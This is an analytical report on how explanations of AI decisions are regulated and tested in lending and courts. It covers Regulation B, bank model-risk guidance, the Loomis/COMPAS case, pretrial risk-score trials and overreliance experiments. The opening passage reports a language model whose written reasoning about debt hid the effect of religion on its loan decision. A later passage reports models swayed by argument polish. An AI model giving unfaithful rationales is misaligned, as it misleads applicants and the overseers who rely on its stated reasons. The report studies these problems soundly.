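If a language model writes the reasons for a lending decision, the lender has to check that those reasons affected the decision. In the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, a notice that copied Claude's reasoning about debt would have broken the accuracy rule. It would also have hidden the effect of religion, which is the kind of discrimination the law is meant to prevent.

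### Which US guidance still stands

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons for their decisions even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on checklist reasons that did not accurately describe the decision. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

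Withdrawing the two circulars did not change lenders' duty to give refused applicants accurate reasons. The regulation that the circulars interpreted remains in force, and it has no exemption for models that are hard to explain. Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator reads the rule, and they may expect less enforcement, but applicants' right to accurate reasons remains.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendments removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group more than others. The other two main changes concern discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, so the notice duty remains. But a notice is now less useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination. If it shows that the lender relied on her postcode,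 she can no longer base a Regulation B claim on the policy's effects alone.

Guidance for banks on managing their models also changed. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists what it rescinded.

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B and its official commentary | Specific, accurate reasons for refusals | In force |
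| CFPB circulars of 2022 and 2023 | Applying that duty to complex algorithms and AI | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| OCC credit scoring guidance of 1997 | How to examine scoring models | Rescinded April 2026 |
| Federal model risk guidance of 2011 | How banks should test and manage models | Replaced April 2026 |
| Federal model risk guidance of 2026 | The same, except for generative and agentic AI | Current, not enforceable |
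| OCC examiner framework of November 2026 | Mainly generative and agentic AI | Current, sets no requirements for banks |

Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused customers all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). An applicant whose bank had recorded her income as 2,400 instead of 4,200 could miss the mistake if the federal notice said only "income". In Colorado the bank would have to show her the figure, though she might overlook it among the rest of the data.

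### An experiment with loan decisions

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) tested explanations in a web game in which people approved or refused loans with advice from an AI. Each participant worked with one model that was right about 90% of the time and another that was right about 65% of the time. They saw either no explanation, a list of important features, a more detailed explanation with context, or an interactive one they could question. Afterwards, they rated their trust.

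| Explanation | Average trust (1 to 5) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.74 |
| Important features | 3.51 | 0.62 |
| Detailed | 3.87 | 0.58 |
| Interactive | 4.22 | 0.61 |

The difference between no explanation and the interactive explanation is 1.24 points, an SMD of about 1.8. That is more than four times the rough estimate of 0.40 from Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis, and we should be suspicious of an effect that large from a small study. Only 15 people took part, so each group had three or four. If these two groups had four people each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 0.1 to 2.4 points.

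Sunny writes that 15 participants were enough to detect a medium-sized effect with 80% power at a 1% significance level. A comparison of two groups would need about 93 people per group to detect a medium SMD of 0.5 at that power and significance level. With four people per group, the study could reliably detect only an SMD of about 2 or more, even at the usual 5% level.

The paper also describes its method inconsistently. It gives the number of loan applications as five in one place and 15 per AI in another, and says the trust questionnaire used a five-point scale that ran from 1 to 7. The participants came from university departments and nearby communities and acted as lenders, so the results don't show how refused applicants would react and are weak evidence about experienced loan officers.

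The bad model was the most useful part of the design because a good explanation should have widened the gap between people's trust in the two AIs. The published averages combine the two, so they don't show whether this happened. Sunny reports that participants were more accepting of the bad model when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it, and takes this to mean that people value a transparent process. It could equally mean that they relied on the model too much, since it gave wrong advice in about a third of cases.

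The website recorded every decision, but the paper reports only questionnaire results. Researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR in a larger version of the study if participants also answered before seeing the advice. Until someone runs that study, the 4.22 figure gives a bank little reason to buy an interactive explanation tool.

### Measuring what applicants do next

Complaint counts are a poor measure of how applicants react to refusals. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and that the agency blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. A rise of that size could hide any effect of better notices. The total also covers much more than refused loans, and researchers will find it harder to pick out the complaints about refusals because the agency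 has decided to stop publishing people's descriptions of what happened (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*).

A lender could learn more by randomly sending refused applicants either its usual notice or one that also includes what would have changed the decision. It could then count how many people corrected their data, how many reapplied and how many eventually got a loan.

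The last count should include everyone who was refused. If the new notice persuades people with no chance of approval not to reapply, the approval rate among those who do reapply will rise without any more people getting loans. If 10% of refused applicants normally get a loan within a year, detecting an increase to 12% requires about 3,800 people in each group, which is feasible for a large lender.

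The lender should also follow the new borrowers to see whether they repay. A notice that helps someone pay off her debts makes her a safer borrower, but some applicants may learn to raise their score without becoming more able to repay, for example by moving money between accounts just before applying. If people who received the new notice default more often than others with the same score, the notice has probably made the model less accurate.

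### What supervisors ask of banks

Bank supervisors care about explanations mainly because a bad model can make the same mistake on thousands of loans. They call the potential losses "model risk". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, describes how a bank should validate a model. Validators assess whether the design makes sense, compare the model's predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change.

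Explanations play a modest part in this process. The guidance suggests that, for some models, validators may find it more practical to use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others than to evaluate its theory. A bank could therefore follow the guidance by benchmarking a complicated model without ever explaining it. The guidance puts more emphasis on the validators, who need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

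The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe. When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold the code, data or method, but the bank should still understand the design and check the results.

The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these systems, including those that help make credit decisions. The OCC calls them "Super Intelligence", the term used in a recent executive order, but also applies the term to ordinary AI. Under the framework, a system's consequences matter more than its technical sophistication. For example, a simple agent that can move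 money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of several factors a bank may consider when it rates the risk of an AI use. The law firm adds that the framework sets no new requirements and leaves existing legal duties unchanged. A bank that lets a language model refuse loans therefore has no specific federal standard for explaining the model to its supervisor, but it must still give every refused applicant accurate reasons. Giving accurate reasons may be harder, because written rationales often omit what caused the output.

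Bank examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use.

#### Why a validator needs more than an applicant

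A validator has to know how the model behaves across all applicants, including how it uses inputs that rarely appear among the four reasons listed in an applicant's notice. For example, length of residence might have predicted repayment well when few people moved, but a new employer has since brought thousands of creditworthy newcomers to the area. Notices that cite length of residence would still accurately report the model's reasons, so the validator has to discover that the model is now wrong about the newcomers.

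Comparing predictions with defaults will often reveal such a problem without any explanation. The comparison works less well for applicants the bank refuses, because they have no repayment record. If the model turns away nearly all newcomers, the bank will have few of their loans to examine. Explanations are most useful to a validator in this case, since they can show that residence is driving the refusals and that the bank should therefore approve some newcomers as a test.

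#### How much explanation to require

In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' institute for financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) consider what to do about models that nobody can explain well. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain their models, but existing rules cover this only in very general terms. CDBF, a Swiss publication on banking law, points out that a strict reading of the rules would in effect prohibit the most advanced models, including some that might manage risk better.

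Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose requiring more explanation where more is at stake. A chatbot for staff would need less explanation than a model that makes decisions about customers. They would also let banks use a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the banks have adequate safeguards.

They suggest tighter limits when a bank uses a model to calculate regulatory capital, the money it must have available to absorb losses. Supervisors could restrict complicated models to certain kinds of risk, or set an output floor. If a standard formula requires €100 million and the floor is 70%, the bank must hold at least €70 million, whatever its model calculates. The floor limits the damage from a mistake without requiring anyone to understand the model. Loan decisions are usually yes or no, so a refused applicant has no equivalent protection, and the case for accepting an unexplained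 model is weaker in lending.

### Whether poor explanations keep banks from using AI

Many financial firms use AI that they only partly understand. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17% of uses. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that the survey covered 118 firms and that nearly half of those using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it.

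Firms therefore don't need to fully understand AI before they start using it. But the 75% includes any use of AI, and a bank that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings may still refuse to use AI to approve mortgages. The figure doesn't show how many lenders use models they can't explain.

Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which firms ranked lack of explainability among the top risks of AI. The persistent obstacles to adoption, however, were poor data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff. A bank can evidently regard unexplained models as risky and still deploy them, or fail to deploy an explainable model because of poor data or old systems.

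Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that UK banks and insurers, at meetings about barriers to adoption, saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules either. Chief risk officers did discuss explainability, data quality and monitoring as part of applying the existing principles. This is weak evidence that current rules cause no difficulty, because firms have an interest in telling a regulator that they need no more regulation.

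A survey for the software companies SAS and Microsoft suggests that performance may matter more to banks than explanation. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reports that 63% of 300 banking leaders would use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. Both companies sell AI products to banks, and the question was hypothetical, so the figure needs to be tested by better research.

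For credit scoring, a black box may offer little or no gain over a simpler model, as in the FICO competition that Rudin describes. Suppose a black box would reduce defaults on €1 billion of loans from 3.0% to 2.9%. Unpaid debt would fall by €1 million, and losses by €500,000 if the bank usually recovers half. The bank should keep the simpler model if validating the black box and checking its refusal notices would cost an extra €600,000 a year, but switch if a new explanation method cut that cost to €300,000.

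In this example, a better explanation method leads to adoption by making compliance cheaper, without anyone having to trust the model more. Regulation can also make explanations a condition of adoption, because a US lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't produce accurate reasons. But once the reasons meet the legal standard, making them clearer or more persuasive gives the lender no further legal incentive to adopt the model.

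The CFPB withdrew its circulars in May 2025, which offers a way to test how much regulation matters. If concern about explanations was holding lenders back, use of complicated models should have grown faster in the US after the withdrawal than in countries whose guidance stayed the same. A researcher would need data on lending specifically, and would have to allow for better and cheaper models and for the notice duty, which did not change. According to a letter on RegAlert, the Bank of England planned a fourth survey for 2026. The Bank could help by asking firms which models they had considered for credit decisions and rejected, and why.

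## Explanations in courts

US lenders have to give refused applicants accurate reasons even when they use a complicated model to decide. US criminal courts have been less demanding. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing although its developer kept the calculation secret.

### What Eric Loomis could not see

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, shown as three bars on a scale of one to ten. He scored high on all three risks: offending before trial, offending again and offending violently. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to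 prison or for how long. The judge still cited them as one reason for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record.

According to the opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, published on FindLaw, Loomis had his COMPAS scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could not see how COMPAS weighted the answers, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that judges knew little more and could not tell, for example, whether the program was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

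The court held that Loomis had received due process because he could correct the answers and argue that the scores were wrong. He could have proved an error in the data, such as a list showing 12 arrests when he had two, but he would have had no evidence if COMPAS gave arrests twice the weight they deserved. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's highest court later gave a refused customer more protection by requiring an explanation of how the agency had used her data.

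Secrecy also affected the court's reasoning. Loomis argued that COMPAS might count being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the program only compared men with men and women with women. Nobody could settle the dispute, yet the court concluded that the program's use of gender made it more accurate.

The court did set conditions. Any report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- the developer has withheld how the program weighs factors and calculates scores
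- nobody has validated it on people in Wisconsin
- some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not treat the scores as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

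The warnings are the same for every defendant. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overestimate the risk posed by minority offenders does not learn whether it has done so for the defendant in court. The duty to cite other factors is also hard to enforce, because a judge can usually find some. Loomis's judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. That may be true, but a judge could be sincere but mistaken about this, and the claim can't be tested because the hearing can't be repeated without the scores.

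The case still matters because any court can defend an AI tool the same way, by saying that the tool was one of several factors and a human made the decision. To find out whether such tools change decisions, researchers have to compare many cases decided with and without them.

### What judges do with risk scores

Researchers have made that comparison with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which some US judges see when deciding whether to release a person who has been arrested. The PSA assigns points for age and criminal history and turns them into scores for the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. It also adds a warning if the risk of violence is high. Unlike COMPAS, it is a simple points system of the kind Rudin recommends.

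A separate set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains that local prosecutors, public defenders and court officials choose these rules together, so the same scores can produce different recommendations in different places. A defendant who fully understood the scores would still not know why the county recommended bail, because the recommendation also depends on local policy and resources.

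*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) described the first randomised trial of such scores in a real court. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the PSA's scores and recommendation in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. In each case, the judge either required cash bail or released the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how often the judge's decision differed from the recommendation.

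| PSA recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89/599 = 14.9% | 70/613 = 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 195/344 = 56.7% | 162/335 = 48.4% |
| All cases | 284/943 = 30.1% | 232/948 = 24.5% |

The judge overrode about a quarter of the PSA's recommendations, including almost half of those for cash bail. Seeing the PSA reduced the judge's disagreement with its recommendations by only 5.6 percentage points. It had some effect on who had to pay cash bail, but the total barely changed, because the judge required it in about 25% of cases with or without the PSA.

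#### Whether the decisions improved

A judge's mistakes are hard to count because nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomly assigning cases to be decided with or without the PSA makes it possible to estimate the change in mistakes, though not the total. Suppose that in 100 cases without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 70 people who behave well and 8 who do not. In 100 cases with the PSA, the numbers are 72 and 7. Because the groups are random, both should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Two more of them received one in the second group, so about two fewer faced unnecessary bail. One fewer person misbehaved on a signature bond, so the PSA would have prevented about three mistakes per 100 cases.

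In the actual trial, the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge's decisions to override the PSA were not reliably correct. Still, following every recommendation would have been worse, because the PSA was harsher than the judge and would have led to more unnecessary bail, especially for non-white people. Llama 3, a language model from Meta that is far weaker than current ones, was also too harsh when the researchers gave it the same information.

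These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same data in the version they published in 2025. The same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. If the judge learned from the PSA which facts to emphasise and applied the lesson to all cases, the comparison would underestimate the PSA's effect.

Scores have influenced sentencing more clearly. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when judges began to receive risk scores for people convicted of serious crimes. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores received shorter ones. However, they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, even though the scores were still available.

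Judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who had high risk scores. According to simulations in the 2024 version, following the algorithm's recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences. Some of these overrides may not be mistakes. A 19-year-old may be likely to reoffend but also deserve a lighter punishment because he is immature. Researchers can compare a diagnosis with a biopsy, but reoffending data alone can't show whether a sentence was right. Measures such as RAIR and RSR are therefore harder to apply in court.

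The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a pretrial tool in Kentucky that was meant to get more people released. Judges overrode its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so racial disparities grew without any increase in total releases. An explanation of the tool's score would not have exposed this, because the disparity came from the judges' responses. To detect it, a court would need to record each override with the judge's reason and compare override rates by race.

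#### Explaining the score to the judge

None of these studies varied the explanation, so they don't show whether a different one would have helped judges use the scores better. But the PSA is fairly easy to understand, and it did not improve the judge's decisions. Making a secret score understandable may be fairer to defendants without making judges more accurate.

A counterfactual explanation may suit judges less well than loan applicants. For example, it might tell a judge that a defendant's risk score would be lower if he had one fewer conviction. An applicant wants to know what to change, but a judge has to decide about the defendant as he is. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, a study of how judges respond to such explanations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), raises this objection in its title. The counterfactual could still help if the conviction is disputed,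 since it would show the judge whether settling the dispute would change the score.

### How people react to losing

The November 2026 ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, a second learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

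| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are large changes, but if the scales ran from 1 to 7, people given explanations were roughly neutral about whether the process was reliable and still leaned towards appealing. The press release's headline, that people trust such decisions if someone explains the AI, is therefore too strong. Every group also imagined a court that used AI, so the results don't show whether people would have had more trust in a judge working without it.

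The researchers attribute much of the effect to procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision was reached, regardless of its outcome. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explaining the AI signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. But the same participants rated both respect and trust, so some may have called the court respectful because they already trusted it.

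If explanations work mainly because they show respect, a false explanation might work just as well, since a court can be courteous and attentive while misdescribing its software. Adding a fourth group that receives an empty or false explanation would test this.

#### Whether people still appeal wrong decisions

The reported results also don't separate right decisions from wrong ones, so they can't show whether people were still willing to appeal the wrong ones. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 150 of the decisions are wrong. The table compares two explanations that both reduce appeals.

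| | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, half of each group appeals | 75 | 425 | 500 |
| Reassuring explanation, 40% of each group appeals | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Informative explanation, 70% of those wrongly decided against and 30% of the others appeal | 105 | 255 | 360 |

The reassuring explanation leaves 15 more wrong decisions unchallenged. The informative one leads 30 more people to challenge wrong decisions and saves the court more work. A court that counted only appeals would see them fall in both cases, and a small fall could even come from the better explanation.

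A follow-up experiment could put a mistake in half the cases, such as an arrest that belongs to someone else, and count how many people in each group find it and appeal. This would be like testing loan officers with wrong advice. Researchers should run it before courts adopt explanations to reduce appeals, because courts benefit from having fewer appeals. An appeal can also help people who never made one. If a program misreads a common type of criminal record, one successful challenge may expose the error in thousands of other cases.

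Flórez Rojas (2025) argues in *Algocracy in the Judiciary* that a court's legitimacy depends both on whether its decisions are normatively correct and on whether society accepts them. The Dublin experiment measured something close to this acceptance.

### What courts owe the people they judge

Philosophers disagree about why a person should be able to challenge a court's decision, and their answers determine how truthful an explanation has to be. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) compares four theories.

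| Theory | Why litigants should be able to contest AI | Whether explanations must be faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | It can prevent costly mistakes | Only if the benefits exceed the costs |
| Dworkinian | People have a moral right to the correct decision | Yes, in principle, because litigants need to find the error |
| Dignitarian | People are rational agents who should take part in decisions about them | Not fully, if the reasons allow a real debate |
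| Relational | Courts should treat people as equals and listen to them | Not necessarily, if people can understand them and see that the court cares about fairness |

In Richard Posner's utilitarian view, legal procedures should minimise the combined total of the harm from wrong decisions and the expense of the procedure itself. If an explanation costs €40 per case and a wrong decision costs society €20,000, explanations are worthwhile if they lead to the correction of at least one extra wrong decision in every 500 cases. On this view, an explanation might be justified for a prison sentence but not for a traffic fine.

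Ronald Dworkin thought that a person with the law on his side was entitled to win even if society lost by it. He did not think that people had a right to the most accurate procedure possible, because courts have to share public money with hospitals and schools. But a defendant can't correct an error that an AI system's explanation conceals, so on this theory it matters whether the explanation is faithful to how the system reached its result. A simpler model that can be explained more faithfully would still be hard to justify if it made many more mistakes.

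Under the other two theories, participation matters even when it doesn't change the result. The dignitarian theory emphasises reasoned debate. The relational theory draws on psychological research showing that people care about fair treatment whether or not they win. Metikoš and van Domselaar cite a 2023 study by Yurrita and others in which people considered algorithmic decisions fairer when they could get an explanation and contest the outcome. The Dublin results fit the relational theory well, but evidence about what people feel can't settle what courts owe them.

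#### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than judges

Zerilli and others, whose argument Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, think that demanding fully faithful explanations from AI is a double standard. A judge's mood or upbringing may influence a ruling, but nobody expects the judgment to mention it. Litigants contest the judge's stated reasons, and stated reasons that they can contest could be enough from a machine too.

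The comparison between judges and programs is weaker than it looks, because an appeal court that rejects a judge's stated reasons may overturn the ruling, even if the judge's real motive was different. A program's score is not tied to its explanation in this way. Suppose an explanation attributes a defendant's high risk score to his 12 arrests, but the score really came from his neighbourhood. If he proves that he has only two arrests, the corrected score may hardly change, and the judge may conclude that his objection was unimportant. One program can also repeat its mistake in every court that uses it.

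Metikoš and van Domselaar prefer the relational theory because it takes account of people who lack money, time or technical knowledge. But they add that explanations must be faithful, because unfaithful ones could become "procedural sedatives" that make people feel fairly treated while injustices continue. They also want explanations to address the litigant's own case. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts case outcomes for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, gives users only a general account of how it works, which would not help someone dispute a particular prediction.

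Even faithful, specific explanations may not be enough, because most defendants and lawyers can't audit software. Some scholars call this problem the transparency fallacy. A defendant can recognise a false arrest record, but he would need an expert to show that the program gave a correct one the wrong weight. A right to an explanation may therefore be of little use to a poor defendant unless the court also pays for the expert.

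### The judge's duty to give reasons

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, already gives people the right to receive a reasoned judgment and to see the material before the court. Judges don't have to answer every argument, but they must address those that could decide the case. So if a defendant argues that a risk score is wrong and the score could affect the outcome, the judge should respond. As of December 2025, according to Metikoš and van Domselaar, no case law had clarified what Article 6 requires when judges use AI.

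The defendant can raise the argument only if they know that the judge used AI. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions are little help, because judges normally make the final decision themselves. Article 86 of the AI Act fits this situation better, if it already applies.

Legal scholars have discussed two ways to extend judges' duty to give reasons. The first would require a judge to state whether she used AI, at what stage, how much of its output she adopted and what part it played in the decision. The second would require her to explain how the system works. She could meet the first requirement from her own knowledge, but for the second she would have to rely on the developer, and in Loomis's case the developer refused to disclose the method.

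Requiring disclosure is the better place to start, because it takes little effort and allows the defendant to ask for more. But a judge who has to write an extra page about a chatbot may prefer not to mention it, and a court would struggle to detect this without records of what its staff use. A judge who does disclose may also misunderstand her own reasoning, and write that a score confirmed her view when the score had changed it.

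The duty to give reasons is meant partly to make judges think carefully, because a judge who can't write a convincing argument for her decision may realise that it is wrong. She loses this check if she decides first and has a language model write the argument. The text may be legally sound without describing her reasoning or the model's. Courts could still let a model correct grammar or summarise the history of a case, while requiring the judge to write the reasons for the decision.

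### Which tools courts are adopting

Courts have adopted AI mostly to get through their workload, and mainly to assist judges. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe several systems:

| System | Country | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| OLGA | Germany | Sorts cases and finds information in thousands of files |
| OxRec | Sweden | Predicts whether prisoners will reoffend |
| Rotterdam District Court pilot | Netherlands | Helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases |
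| INACIA | Brazil | Assesses whether cases have legal merit and gives reasons |

These uses need different kinds of explanation. If OLGA puts a case in the wrong category, a clerk can see the mistake by reading the file. OxRec's prediction can't be checked that way, because it is about what the prisoner might do in the future. INACIA uses a language model to write reasons for its assessments, so a court would have to test whether those reasons affected the result.

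Official reports list more than a hundred AI tools in Europe's courts. Some judges and clerks also use AI informally, without clear rules, so the official count probably underestimates use. These informal users may get no training and may leave no record for a litigant to challenge.

A good explanation has not been a condition of adoption. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, although the developer kept the method secret. Nobody had completed a validation study for the state by the time of the *Loomis* decision. ADELE's developers piloted it with judges although it can't explain individual predictions. Explanations may still affect adoption, because courts may have rejected other opaque systems without announcing it.

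Language models may be unsuitable for deciding cases even if they explain their decisions well. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be "Talked Into" Verdicts* (2026) reports on research by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, who tested models on difficult legal questions from real cases and found that the quality of the arguments significantly influenced the models' decisions. Good arguments should influence human judges too, but a model that responds to polish more than substance would favour whoever can afford the better lawyer. Its explanation might not reveal this, since it could repeat the winning side's case.

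Recent guidance in Ireland deals with the more basic problem of invented sources. In August 2026, the president of Ireland's High Court issued a practice direction on AI for lawyers and people who bring cases themselves. It was due to take effect in September, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyers could face sanctions including costs if AI leads to fake citations* (2026). Courts elsewhere have had similar problems. In a UK asylum case, a barrister used Microsoft's Copilot, which cited legal authorities that did not exist.

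Fake citations are among the easier AI errors to catch, because anyone can look up a cited case and the lawyer who filed the citation is accountable for it. But when a judge relies on a risk score, the defendant may have no source to check, and penalties for careless lawyers don't help him.

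## Arranging the decision so that people check the explanation

Unlike most defendants, a loan officer can often check the facts behind a score. Take the applicant whose bank recorded her monthly income as €2,400 instead of €4,200. If the bank's system gives that figure as the main reason for refusing her, the explanation is faithful, and the officer can find the mistake by checking the payslip in the same file. But if the officer accepts the recommendation without opening the payslip, the bank refuses her because of the wrong figure, just as it would have without an explanation.

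### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. A person can accept the advice, check it using the explanation, or do the task alone. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, and easy enough to be worthwhile.

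Here is an invented example. An AI gets 10 in 100 loan applications wrong. Checking its explanation would catch 8 of those 10 mistakes, and each mistake that gets through costs the officer 40 minutes of extra work later. Checking therefore saves her an average of

0.10 × 0.8 × 40 = 3.2 minutes per application,

so it pays only if it takes less time than that. The table adds the time she spends now to the average time she loses later. It assumes that deciding alone takes 15 minutes and that she, too, would get 10 in 100 wrong.

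| Invented situation | Accept | Check | Decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 6 minutes | 4.0 min | 6.8 min | 19.0 min |
| A link to the payslip cuts checking to 2 minutes | 4.0 min | 2.8 min | 19.0 min |
| Checking takes 6 minutes, but each mistake costs 100 | 10.0 min | 8.0 min | 25.0 min |
| Checking takes 2 minutes, but the AI errs in only 2 in 100 | 0.8 min | 2.2 min | 19.0 min |

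In the last row, the AI is better, so checking is not worth the officer's time, although each remaining mistake is just as bad for the applicant. The officer's calculation also leaves out the applicant's loss. If a wrong refusal harms the applicant and the bank ten times as much as it harms the officer, they would want her to spend up to 32 minutes checking in the first situation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Highlighting reduced overreliance in large mazes, which take much longer to solve alone, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than no explanation.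 When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because anyone can confirm the answer by following it to the exit. Shapley values can show a loan officer in seconds that low income lowered an applicant's result by 0.15, but not whether the applicant would repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that their mazes involved low stakes and flawless explanations. A bank can make its explanations easier to check by linking each reason to the document that would confirm or contradict it.

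### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision so that people have to think before they accept advice. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise that ingredient.

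Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a statement of its confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
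| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. At those rates, it would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 79% of the time. That threshold is rough because it comes from rounded averages in one experiment, but a hospital with a very accurate system shouldn't assume that forcing will improve its results.

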